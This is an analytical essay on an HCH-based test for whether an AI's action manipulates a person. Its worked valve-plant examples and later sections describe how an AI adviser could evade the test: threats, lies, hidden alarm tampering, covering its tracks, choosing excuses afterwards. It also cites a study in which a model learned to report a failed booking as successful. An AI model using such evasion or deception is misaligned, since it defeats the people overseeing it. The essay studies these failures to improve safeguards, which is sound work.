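It's unclear whether the tree can succeed without anyone in it being fluent. The individual steps may not require fluency. One copy can look up a rule, another can apply it to a single line, and a third can check the result, much as a clerk can carry out one step of a long calculation without knowing what it is for. But someone has to decide which line to write next, which seems to take the kind of overview that physicists spend years acquiring, and the person at the top has only one day and the answers to ten questions to work with.

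*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises the same doubt using the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them through flashes of insight that he could not explain. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims. So breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps seems enough to verify such results, but there is little reason to think it would reproduce the intuition that found them. A commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how such a mind operates and then copy its methods, which could take far more effort than the original thinking.

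For a measure of manipulation, HCH has to express what a particular person cares about, not discover general relativity. But people often can't explain their values any better than Ramanujan could explain his continued fractions, and an engineer's sense that something is wrong with the plant may be lost when it is split into ten questions.

### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can run the ideal HCH, which requires perfect copies and, in its pure form, infinitely many of them. Christiano therefore defined versions that use real components. If P is a prediction program, then

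HCHᴾ = P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ

He defined two others that follow the same pattern. In max-HCHᴬ, a learning program A searches for the answer that a person with access to max-HCHᴬ would rate highest. In the market version, traders bet on what a person would say after consulting the market.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P guesses what the ideal tree of perfect copies would answer. In HCHᴾ, P imitates a person who has been consulting P, so P's mistakes can affect that person's answers. Suppose a question takes ten steps in sequence, and P imitates the person correctly 95% of the time at each step. If one mistake spoils the result, HCHᴾ gets the right answer about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A direct prediction of HCH doesn't have to go through those steps, and Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general.

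The advantage of HCHᴾ is that people can train it. In Christiano's earlier essay, the program answers by itself 99% of the time. In the other 1%, a practice question also goes to a real person, who works on it with the program's help, and the program learns from a log of these answers. Practice questions can't be random strings, because nearly all of those are gibberish, and a program could get 99.999% of them right while failing on every question that makes sense. So the program also learns to predict which questions come up in real work, and practises on those.

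No such check exists for a direct prediction of HCH, because nobody sees what HCH would have answered. Another version of *Humans Consulting HCH* makes this point about max-HCHᴬ. Having A maximise the score HCH itself would give seems much more likely to produce good actions, but nobody can supply those scores for training.

Orthonormal's proposal is on the harder side of this divide because the AI has to reason about the person's HCH. If that were an HCHᴾ built from the AI's own predictions, the AI's mistakes or manipulations would become part of the standard used to judge it. Christiano also doubted that HCHᴾ would be as capable as the predictor inside it, and was unsure whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgment. A more guarded person makes less use of the answers they receive, which makes the system safer but less capable.

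### Why not simulate an hour?

A simpler reference would be the AI's prediction of the person's behaviour over the next hour. Orthonormal preferred HCH because it can in principle capture a person's long-term and extrapolated preferences (what they would want after learning more and thinking it through). Orthonormal most wanted to protect these preferences from manipulation.

Simulating an uneventful hour would not reveal the engineer's misplaced trust in the adviser. Asking HCH whether to believe the adviser or a gauge probably would, but so would simulating an hour in which the adviser and the gauge disagree. HCH has a clearer advantage for questions that no simulated hour of behaviour would settle, such as who should be able to switch the adviser off ten years from now.

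HCH may also leave out some effects that a simulated hour would include. If a rude message puts the engineer in a bad mood until lunch, the next hour will go differently, but the engineer's considered views about the plant may be unchanged. The drawback is that a short panic can do permanent damage. If a message panics the engineer into opening the wrong valve in the first five minutes, it has harmed the engineer even if a day's reflection would undo the panic.

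### Is a wide tree the same as long reflection?

The argument for using HCH this way is that it resembles careful thought. Someone deciding where to live could in principle visit every neighbourhood in every city and compare them on safety, price and a dozen other features. No single person has time to do this, but a tree of copies of that person does. The fixed-point condition can also naturally be read as *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which thinking further about one's views doesn't change them.

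But the tree adds more copies of the person without giving any copy more time to think. Christiano's earlier essay describes the process as "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with only the question and the machine's answers changing. Every copy starts in the state the person was in when copied, so if the adviser has just frightened the engineer, every copy starts out frightened. The copies might calm down if they each had a day, but probably not in Ought's 15 minutes. Whether HCH's answer reflects a considered preference or a mood therefore depends partly on the thinking time t, which orthonormal's post doesn't specify.

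Some preferences also come from experience and can't be reached by argument. An engineer who expects to hate night shifts may come to like them after a year, but copies that each last only a day never get that experience, however many there are. Copies can leave notes for their successors, as in another of Ought's schemes, and a long enough chain of notes could imitate years of study, but notes convey conclusions well and habits and feelings badly.

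A stable view isn't necessarily a wise one. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many four-year-olds took part. He thinks adults may be past some threshold, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the answer. That is plausible for chess, but much less clear for values, where no outcome like checkmate shows that the reasoning has gone wrong.

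All the copies have the same blind spots, too. If it never occurs to the engineer to doubt the company's safety figures, it probably won't occur to any of the copies. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) instead defines the considered view of a person who has asked for help with a decision by the stance that person takes towards arguments and counter-arguments. Other people could supply those arguments, which might expose a blind spot that a tree of copies would preserve. But then there is the problem of who chooses the arguments, and an AI adviser is an obvious and worrying candidate.

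Orthonormal's use of HCH is less demanding than Christiano's in one respect. Christiano wanted answers good enough for a machine to act on. Orthonormal compares two HCHs of the same person, so a bias that affects both equally may largely cancel out. But the comparison also leaves out anything that neither HCH can put into words. If the engineer's attachment to the plant never shows up in the answers, an AI could destroy that attachment without changing the result of the comparison.

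## When does an action count as conveying only a given statement?

Orthonormal's condition compares a person after an AI has acted on them with the same person left alone and given a sentence to read. Let a be the AI's action, x the sentence, and q a question from a chosen set of test questions. The action conveys only x if, across those questions,

HCH(q) given a ≈ HCH(x, q) given the null action

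HCH here means the HCH of the person concerned, such as the engineer at the plant. On the left, every copy in the tree is of the engineer after the adviser has acted. This engineer has read the message, noticed its tone and perhaps worried about it, and then receives only the question q.

On the right, the adviser has done nothing, and the copies are of the engineer after an ordinary morning. The input is x followed by q, for example "The valve is cracked. Should we shut the line down for repair?" If the two HCHs would give nearly the same answers, the adviser's action changed the engineer about as much as x would have. As before, both sides should assume the same sensor readings.

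The sentence appears only on the right because the action has to supply it on the left. A laxer test would put x on both sides, and an action would pass if it changed nothing for an engineer who reads about the crack anyway. Silence would pass that test but fails orthonormal's, because an adviser that sends nothing hasn't conveyed x.

The formula doesn't specify when to copy the engineer. Suppose the copying happens a week after an honest report, when the crew has already replaced the valve. The engineer's HCH would see no need to shut the line down, while the HCH on the right has just read that the valve is cracked and would want a shutdown. The honest report would then fail because the crew had acted on it. Copying the engineer as soon as they have read the message avoids this, but could miss an adviser that builds up misplaced trust a little at a time. Several weeks of messages could instead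 count as a single action, with the engineer copied at the end, but x would then have to include everything the engineer had properly learned in those weeks.

### The valve example in numbers

The table gives invented probabilities that the engineer's HCH answers yes to each of two test questions. The statement x is "the valve is cracked". In the last row, the adviser reports the crack and adds that it will tell the plant manager about engineers who question its readings.

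| Engineer's situation | "Shut down for repair?" | "Audit the AI this month?" |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Null action, with x as text | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Honest report | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Report with pressure | 0.91 | 0.20 |

On the repair question, a plain comparison with the null action gives the honest report an impact of 0.79, the same as in the first valve example. The HCH condition instead compares 0.89 with 0.90, so the impact is only 0.01. The engineer has changed a great deal, but the sentence alone would have produced almost all of that change.

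The report with pressure also differs from the baseline by 0.01 on the repair question, but it fails on the audit question, where the probability is 0.20 instead of 0.70. A cracked valve gives the engineer no reason to leave the AI unaudited, so the sentence can't explain the drop.

If the test had included only the repair question, the threat would have passed. In the comments on the post, orthonormal suggested asking whether the person approves of various aspects of the AI's policy, and the audit question is one such question.

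An action can also fail by conveying too little. If the adviser wrote only that "a fitting somewhere on the line may need attention", the engineer's HCH might favour a shutdown with probability 0.40. That is 0.50 away from the baseline, the same distance as the threat on the audit question, even though the message puts no pressure on anyone. The message fails because it conveys a weaker statement than x, and it might pass easily if x were changed to match.

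So the result depends on how x is chosen. The designers could fix it in advance, the AI could declare one for each message, or the measure could use whichever statement gives the smallest difference. A commenter asked where x comes from, but the post doesn't settle the question.

### From "≈" to a number

Orthonormal's post has only the sign "≈" and the phrase "over a distribution of questions". The most direct way to turn this into a number is

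impact(a, x) = average over q of d(HCH(q) given a, HCH(x, q) given the null action)

where d is some measure of the distance between two distributions of answers. The post leaves open the choice of d, the test questions and how small the result has to be. The mention of a distribution suggests an average, but a designer could also take the largest distance for any question.

The total variation distance works well for yes/no questions, as in the table. But HCH answers in text, and "shut it down" and "yes, stop the line" are different strings with the same meaning. With long answers, a slight change in the engineer's phrasing could push the distance close to 1 even if the engineer's opinion stayed the same. A designer would have to restrict the questions to a few fixed answers or group the answers by meaning.

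A common alternative is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each answer. Armstrong and Levinstein rejected it as a way to compare whole worlds because the event that the AI is on has probability 1 in one of their worlds and 0 in the other, which makes the divergence infinite. Under the HCH condition, the divergence would be infinite only if the action made possible an answer that the baseline HCH would never give.

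The Kullback–Leibler divergence also gives much more weight to rare answers than the total variation distance does. Suppose an action raises the probability that the engineer's HCH would hand all the alarms over to the AI from one in a million to 0.01. The total variation distance is 0.01, the same as for the honest report on the repair question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 150 times as large as for that report, which seems to better reflect how worried a designer should be.

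A designer may also want to count changes in only one direction, as relative reachability does. For the audit question, counting only losses would penalise an action that made the engineer less willing to audit the AI, but not one that made them more willing.

When the adviser is uncertain about the person, there are also two ways to calculate the distance. Suppose the adviser thinks the engineer is equally likely to be of a type that favours an audit or of a type that opposes one. An action that reversed both types' opinions would leave the overall probability of a yes at 0.50, so a distance calculated from that probability would be 0. Calculating the distance for each type and then averaging would give 1. The second method is better for detecting manipulation, because the engineer is in fact one type or the other.

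### Averages, maximums and weights

An average can hide a serious change among many harmless ones. Suppose there are 100 test questions, and the report with pressure differs from the baseline by 0.50 on the audit question and by 0.01 on each of the others. Its maximum difference is 0.50, but its average is about 0.015, close to the 0.010 average of an honest report that differs by 0.01 on every question.

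But taking the maximum over all questions makes the honest report fail if one of them is "did the adviser send you a message today?" The engineer who received the report would say yes, and the engineer who only read x would say no, so the distance is close to 1.

A designer can't just drop the question "how far do you trust the adviser?", because misplaced trust is one of the main things the test should detect. But an honest report that proves correct gives the engineer a good reason to trust the adviser more, and the baseline engineer, who reads only an unsigned sentence, has no such reason. Changing x to "the adviser reports that the valve is cracked" would help, since the baseline engineer would then know where the information came from.

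A maximum also doesn't depend on how many answers have changed. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' games, a program has to push a box out of its way, and taking the shortest route means pushing it into a corner from which it can't be recovered. One of the penalties reached its highest value after any irreversible move, so the program had no reason to take the slightly longer route and leave the box in a better place. Similarly, once an AI has completely reversed a person's answer to one question, a maximum adds no penalty for reversing the rest.

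The resulting number could serve as a strict limit or as a penalty, and orthonormal had both uses in mind. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties for side effects in general because a strict limit can rule out the task itself. For example, a rule against irreversible changes would forbid making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. If breaking eggs is only penalized, a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. This flexibility is less desirable for manipulation, because a large enough reward could also outweigh the penalty for a threat.

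In the valve case, though, a penalty now works. Take the objective and the shutdown probabilities from the first valve table, and let the impact be the larger of the two distances under the HCH condition. Silence gets no penalty if the designer pairs it with an empty statement. With weight w, the scores are

silence: 1.0

honest report: 8.9 − 0.01w

report with pressure: 9.9 − 0.50w

The honest report scores highest at any weight between about 2 and 790. No weight did that in the first valve example.

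Averaging over 100 questions shrinks the range of weights that work to between about 204 and 790. With 1,000 questions and still only one that reveals the pressure, no weight works. The threat beats the honest report until the weight reaches about 2,000, but silence beats the honest report well before that. The test questions therefore need to give substantial weight to subjects where pressure is likely to show, such as oversight of the AI.

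### Similar comparisons in experiments

Nobody can ask a person's HCH anything, but researchers have made comparisons of this shape with simulated users and with real people.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had to choose a baseline, a distance and weights. They studied recommender systems, which choose what to show people online and can gain by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. Their ideal baseline was the preferences a user would develop if "omniscient", able to see and take in all the available content. That is impractical, so they used the preferences a user would develop from random recommendations. Their distance was the value of the items users chose, judged by the users' final preferences, minus the value of the same items judged by the baseline preferences.

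In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a system trained only to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' final preferences and −1.09 by their baseline preferences, a difference of 8.58. When the system was also rewarded for satisfying the users' initial and baseline preferences, it scored 5.28 and 4.57 respectively. The difference fell to 0.71, and engagement fell by about 30%. The users were artificial, the setting was designed to encourage manipulation, and the system was trained on the users' true responses. Still, the result shows that a penalty on influence can leave a system useful when the penalty's baseline allows people to change.

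Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran an experiment that resembles the valve table more closely. They asked 903 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after one of three interactions with an AI. Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, by 11.8 among those who read a single message from the AI, and by 1.4 among those who chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

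The unrelated chat is roughly the null action, and the single message is roughly the null action plus text. After adjustment for people's starting beliefs, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat, but by only 2.8 points more than the message. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.1 to 5.7, so we can't tell whether the dialogue and the message are "roughly equal" without first deciding how much difference is acceptable. The message was also much more than a bare statement, because the AI wrote it to persuade and tailored it to each reader. Finally, the results are group averages of quick ratings of one belief, whereas HCH would give a single person's considered answers to many questions.

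In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues varied the AI's instructions. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard dialogue, by 11.6 when they told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them, and by only 3.8 when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from content that a text could convey.

The source of the content also matters. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop in belief of about 2 points. The HCH condition doesn't account for this unless x names its source, and the engineer's HCH may have little idea how much to believe a sentence with no named source.

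*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also compared conversation with text, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group turned over cards with one-sided arguments about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The others talked to an AI with a hidden goal, and in half of those conversations the AI also had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear.

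In the policy studies, the AI used such techniques in 30.3% of its responses when it had those instructions and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. So the amount of influence beyond that of a text is a poor guide to how manipulative the methods were, at least when the measure is a single opinion. The cards were also slanted, and the comparison leaves out any effect of that slant, just as it would leave out the effect of any slant in x.

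### What each comparison holds fixed

Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for messages includes the AI's exact message in both of the cases it considers and compares everything else in the world. The HCH condition uses a plain statement in one of its two cases and compares only the person's answers, so each method detects effects that the other misses.

The table below applies the exemption and the HCH condition to the valve case. The figures for the exemption are those worked out earlier. For the HCH condition, x is still "the valve is cracked" and the impact is the largest distance for any question. The test now also includes the question "is gas leaking into the control room?" The HCH answers yes with probability 0.05 if the engineer has only read x, and 0.85 if the adviser has lied about a leak.

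| Adviser's action | Impact with the message exempt | Impact under the HCH condition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | 0.01 |
| Honest report, and disables an alarm without the engineer noticing | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Report with pressure | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lie about a gas leak | 0 | 0.80 |

The HCH condition detects the threat and the lie because the baseline engineer reads only about the valve. Disabling the alarm changes the world but not the engineer, so only the exemption, which compares whole worlds, detects it. A designer could cover all three harmful actions in the table by applying both penalties.

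Another approach is to evaluate an AI's actions as if they had no effect on the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it should be in, such as someone's political beliefs. Their AI evaluates each action as if the delicate part were in the state a default action would have left it in, but still counts the action's other effects. The AI therefore has no incentive to change people's beliefs.

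This also removes the incentive to inform people. If the engineer's beliefs are delicate, the adviser evaluates an honest report as if the engineer still didn't know about the crack, so the calculated probability of a shutdown stays at 0.10 and the report scores no better than silence. The designers could exempt beliefs about valves, but they would have to sort a person's beliefs into delicate and ordinary ones. The HCH condition requires them to specify only what the person may learn.

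Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an AI with no incentive to change someone's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. They consider this safe only if the beliefs are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The HCH condition doesn't need that assumption, because it counts any change in the person's answers, whether or not the AI intended it.

### Effects the condition allows

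Because the condition measures change in one person, an action can have large physical effects and still pass if that person never notices them. Disabling the alarm passes only as long as the engineer believes the alarm is working. If the engineer found out, they would answer questions about the alarm differently, and the action would fail because x doesn't mention an alarm. Used alone, the condition would give an adviser that had tampered with the alarm a reason to hide the tampering.

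The comparison also doesn't detect effects on other people. If the adviser frightens the night shift and the day-shift engineer never hears about it, the engineer's HCH gives the same answers as before. An AI with several developers would need a separate comparison for each. These omissions matter less in the wider impact penalty that orthonormal had in mind, which would cover the night shift's fear in its other terms and use the HCH comparison for manipulation.

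The condition also allows any effect that x itself has on the person. If x is "gas is leaking into the control room", the lie about the leak passes, because the baseline engineer reads the same false sentence and is just as likely to believe it. Orthonormal accepted that the test does not exclude manipulative statements, and hoped to reduce manipulation to the forms that would also work as text given to HCH. An adviser could then gain from weeks of flattery, or from a threat in the middle of a night shift, only if some permitted statement would have changed the engineer's considered answers in the same way.

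The protection this gives depends on what x may contain, since a 200-page argument leaves much more room for manipulation than a short sentence about a valve. HCH has far more time than the engineer to look for mistakes in such an argument, but *universality and security amplification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a clever argument that would lead every copy of a person to sabotage the work they share. Limiting x to short factual sentences would exclude most arguments of this kind, but it would also penalise the adviser for any explanation that changed the engineer's mind more than those sentences could.

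## How could an AI pass the test and still manipulate?

Limiting the length of x only stops manipulation that needs a long argument. The few comments under orthonormal's post describe ways to manipulate people without one. These methods matter because an AI that chooses among plans under a penalty will favour any plan that achieves the objective without showing up on the test, even if nobody built the AI to deceive.

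### Small shifts on large decisions

One commenter saw a problem with orthonormal's test even if its questions were fixed and sensible. An action might change the answers only slightly but greatly change what happens when someone acts on them.

Suppose a message raises the probability that the engineer's HCH chooses wrongly by 0.01 on a decision worth 10,000 units, such as whether the AI should control the emergency shutdown. The expected loss is 100 units. Another message shifts the choice of gasket supplier, a decision worth 10 units, by 0.30, so the expected loss is 3 units. Measured by total variation distance, the gasket message has 30 times as much influence, although the shutdown message causes about 33 times the expected loss. The honest report in the valve example also produced a shift of 0.01, so no limit on the distance can allow that report and block the shutdown message.

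The damage is greater if people simply follow the more probable answer. If an HCH favours giving the AI control with probability 0.495, they would take that as a no, but a shift of 0.01 would raise the probability to 0.505 and change the answer to yes.

Orthonormal replied to this objection by suggesting approval questions, such as the one about an audit. Keeping the answers to those questions free of manipulation is especially important if the AI will later consult the person's HCH for guidance. The questions cover the right subjects, but a shift of 0.01 on one of them still counts as only 0.01.

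Approval is also a poor safeguard when an AI gains by increasing it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Orthonormal's test offers some protection against this, because an unexplained rise in approval counts as a difference just as a fall does.

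The more direct repair is to multiply each distance by what is at stake, which gives the two messages their proper scores of 100 and 3. But someone has to supply the stakes, 10,000 and 10, and those depend on what people value. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a fully general low-impact AI that is neutral about values is impossible, though low impact becomes easier to define if the AI's values are closer to ours and its physical reach is limited. A commenter on the post objected that this argument "seems to prove too much", since it would also rule out any friendly behaviour. The commenter pointed out that designers choose which goals an impact measure tracks, and thought AUP might need to track only whether the AI is switched on.

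Orthonormal's approval questions rest on a similar idea. Almost everyone has a reason to want to be able to correct an AI, whatever else they care about, so designers can give oversight a high weight without knowing much about people's other values. That seems right, but it does little to protect an engineer whom the adviser has talked into leaving the union if the engineer's views on oversight haven't changed.

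To cover such cases, the designers could ask the baseline HCH how much each question matters, since the AI hasn't influenced that version of the engineer. But this brings back the need to know what people value, and it gives up orthonormal's hope that an AI might recognise that two sets of answers agree without working out the answers. Weighting questions by importance also magnifies small errors on high-stakes questions. An honest report would lose 100 points for a harmless discrepancy of 0.01 on the shutdown question, and the discrepancy would have to fall below 0.0003 for the report to lose fewer points than the gasket message.

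### There and back

The same commenter imagined an AI that overpowers people, takes their resources, and coerces them into answering the questions in a "natural way". The commenter suggested that impact may be more like the distance travelled than the distance between start and finish.

In a milder version, the adviser falsely warns the engineer that someone on site is tampering with the alarms. The engineer's probability that this is true rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the engineer hands over the alarm codes for safekeeping. The adviser then explains that it was a false alarm, and the probability falls back to 0.2. Two ways of measuring the change are

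displacement = |final probability − starting probability| = 0

path length = sum of |each change| = 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4

If the designers copy the engineer only at the end of the day, the HCH condition measures displacement and finds none on this question. A question about who holds the alarm codes would reveal the handover, unless the list omits it or the engineer has forgotten. An AI with enough power over people could also make the engineer forget. In debates about free will, philosophers discuss the radical reprogramming of most of a person's mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "global manipulation". An AI capable of that could restore whatever the test examines.

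This is offsetting, as in the game with the vase. Lindner and colleagues say an agent that offsets "covers up its tracks". Someone replied to the commenter that the problem is an important objection to impact penalties in general, but didn't offer a solution.

Measuring after every message would catch the belief while it was at 0.9. Under a stepwise baseline with nothing else changing, the penalties for the warning and the retraction would add up to exactly the path length. But the adviser would then have a reason never to retract the warning, since calming the engineer would add another 0.7 to the penalty. It would also have a reason not to correct honest mistakes. If it wrongly raised a belief from 0.2 to 0.6, its total penalty would be 0.4 if it left the error alone and 0.8 if it corrected it.

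### What a path measure costs an honest teacher

Suppose an honest adviser passes on three pieces of evidence about the valve as they come in. A pressure reading suggests a crack, a maintenance record suggests that the sensor is faulty, and an inspection finds the crack. The engineer's belief that the valve is cracked goes from 0.1 to 0.6, down to 0.3 and up to 0.95. The path length is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.65 = 1.45, slightly more than for the staged false alarm. The adviser could have reduced it to 0.85 by leaving out the maintenance record. A penalty on path length therefore discourages an adviser from mentioning conflicting evidence.

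There is a less arbitrary way to decide how much movement is too much. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, studied people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1 − p). For an ideal learner, they show, the two balance on average:

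expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. Each case is equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. This equality depends on squaring the changes in belief, and they note that summing the absolute changes doesn't work.

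This suggests penalizing the adviser only for movement in excess of the reduction in uncertainty. The staged false alarm has a movement of 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 and leaves the engineer as uncertain as before, so the excess is 0.98.

An honest adviser stays within budget only on average. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the valve is cracked, and the adviser's report will move this belief to either 0.9 or 0. The engineer's current belief must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones, so the report that raises it to 0.9 has a probability of 1/9.

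| Report | Probability | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The valve is cracked" | 1/9 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| "The valve is sound" | 8/9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The excess averages zero, but it is large for the rare report that the engineer most needs to hear. If the designers penalize the excess of each message separately, the adviser has a reason to suppress that report. If they penalize the total over a year instead, the adviser can lower the total with reassuring reports, and 13 of them would offset the staged false alarm.

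Slow persuasion would use even less of the budget. Raising a belief from 0.5 to 1 in ten equal steps produces a movement of only 0.025 while reducing uncertainty by 0.25. The person's belief moves too little for how certain they become, and a one-sided budget would reward that. Penalising too little movement as well wouldn't settle individual cases, because Augenblick and Rabin find that a single record of very small changes can never statistically rule out an ideal learner. The adviser that wins the engineer's trust over several weeks produces this kind of record.

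Real people also exceed the budget without an AI's influence. Augenblick and Rabin found that the beliefs of more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that Americans' beliefs about their future wages moved more than five times as much as their uncertainty fell. A designer could adjust the budget for each person, since forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others, but the people whose beliefs usually move the most would then get the least protection.

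Errors in measuring beliefs make this worse. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that independent noise in each estimate adds twice its variance to the movement at every step, which makes a rational agent appear to overreact. If the adviser's estimates of the engineer's belief have a typical error of 0.05, the noise adds 0.005 per step. After 50 steps it has added 0.25, the largest budget a yes/no belief can have.

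It is better to compare the engineer's whole path with a baseline path and add up the gaps between them. In the valve case, the baseline engineer reads the same three pieces of evidence at the same times, so the honest teacher receives almost no penalty for the changes of direction. In the staged false alarm, the baseline engineer reads no warning and stays at 0.2. The gap is 0.7 at every hourly check while the false belief lasts, adding up to 3.5 after five checks.

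Carroll and colleagues built their penalty for recommender systems in this way, adding up differences from a "safe" course of preferences over time. They warn that any list of safe courses is likely to be incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on harmless changes. In their simulations, a model that had learned from users' past choices estimated this sum at 3.53 for the system trained only on engagement, when the true value was 8.58. For the penalised system, it estimated 1.54 when the true value was 0.71. The model ranked the two systems correctly, which may be enough for choosing between designs, but a manipulative system would have received less than half the penalty it should have.

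Comparing paths doesn't settle what the baseline engineer should read. If x includes the adviser's false warning about the alarms, the baseline engineer believes it too, and the test doesn't penalize the staged false alarm.

### If any statement will do

The commenter who asked where x comes from worried that an AI could pull a gun on a person to get what it wants and still pass the test, as long as some argument could have persuaded the person and left them in the same state. The formula as written allows this, because it doesn't require the AI to have told the person x. An AI that is free to choose x can act first and search for a suitable statement afterwards.

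An unrelated argument that matches is hard to find, because the match would have to hold on every test question, including any about guns. Describing the threat is an easier way to get a match. In the valve example, the report with pressure failed because it cut the probability of approving an audit to 0.20. If x is "the valve is cracked, and the adviser will tell the plant manager about engineers who question its readings", an HCH that reads it might approve the audit with probability 0.22. The distance would then fall from 0.50 to 0.02, and the threat would pass the test as information about what the adviser will do.

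The commenter wondered whether x should have to be a "reasonable equivalent" of the action. The discussion didn't settle on a rule, but there are at least three candidates.

The designers could require x to be what the AI actually said, as Armstrong and Levinstein do in their exemption. An AI with a gun then couldn't pass the test by citing an argument it never made. But for an adviser that acts only through text, this rule puts nearly everything it does into the baseline. Only the effects of timing, repetition and the engineer's state when reading would be left outside it.

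Alternatively, the test could require x to be true. This would rule out the lie about the gas leak if someone other than the adviser can check it. It wouldn't rule out the threat, because the adviser makes its statement true by being willing to carry out the threat. The AI could also still look for a true excuse afterwards. Suppose a hospital relies on the plant's output, and knowing this would persuade the engineer to keep the line running. The AI could frighten the engineer into keeping it running without mentioning the hospital, then use the hospital as its excuse.

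The strictest option is for the designers to fix the permitted statements in advance, for example as a list of reports that name a part and a fault. This prevents the AI from searching for a convenient x, but also from freely reporting anything the designers failed to foresee, such as a strange smell in the canteen.

| Case | x must be what the AI said | x must be true | x must be on a fixed list |
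|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, excused by a true argument that the AI never made | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Lie about a gas leak | Passes | Fails | Passes if leaks are on the list |
| Spoken threat that the AI would carry out | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Honest report of an unforeseen fault | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Requiring all three would stop every manipulator in the table, but also the honest report of the unforeseen fault. This might be acceptable for a plant adviser, since a person could review unusual reports before they went out. But no one could write the list for a general assistant, because its users may ask about anything. These rules also don't address the separate problem of whether carefully chosen true statements can manipulate.

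### When x is the manipulation

Confining manipulation to text given to HCH, as orthonormal hoped to do, helps only if HCH is harder to fool than the engineer. It might be, because the person at the top of the tree doesn't have to read a persuasive text from start to finish. They can give each step to a separate copy, and a text that works through rhythm or length would lose much of its force when split up this way. They can also ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, try the argument again with the details changed, and ask why anyone would want them to read it.

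How much this helps depends on why the engineer misses the flaw. Suppose a tired engineer overlooks a bad step 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, five copies checking the same step all miss it about 17% of the time. But if the flaw falls in one of the engineer's blind spots, five checks are no better than one.

A text can also exploit the tree. It can make part of its case to the reader at the top and raise questions that lead the copies to work out the rest themselves. Each copy then sees a piece of the case that looks like the engineer's own thinking, and may check it less carefully than it would a stranger's argument. Self-reproducing answers are an extreme case of this.

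Greater resistance doesn't always improve the test, because HCH appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the adviser sends a slick 40-page case for letting it run the alarms without review, and the designers allow that text as x. The engineer's HCH would have supported the plan with probability 0.05 before reading any of it. There are at least three possible outcomes, with invented probabilities:

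| What happens | HCH of the engineer who read the case | HCH given the case as text | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text wins over the engineer, but HCH sees through it as x | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The text wins over both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both HCHs find the flaw | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The test works in the first row. In the second, HCH has spread the manipulation instead of resisting it. In the third, which looks harmless, the engineer at the console may agree to the plan before reflecting, as with a short panic. Simulating the engineer's next hour as well would catch this.

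A more radical alternative is to skip the test and have the AI ask HCH what to do, but this raises the problem of how well anyone can estimate HCH.

### Gaps between the questions

These comparisons rely on the questions that the designers thought to ask. Suppose 99 out of 100 manipulative plans would visibly change at least one answer. A manipulative plan chosen at random would then have a 1% chance of passing the test. But an AI that considered 500 independently chosen plans of this kind would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that passes, and the penalty would steer it to that plan. A test's success rate on manipulations that people think of is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on those that an optimiser selects.

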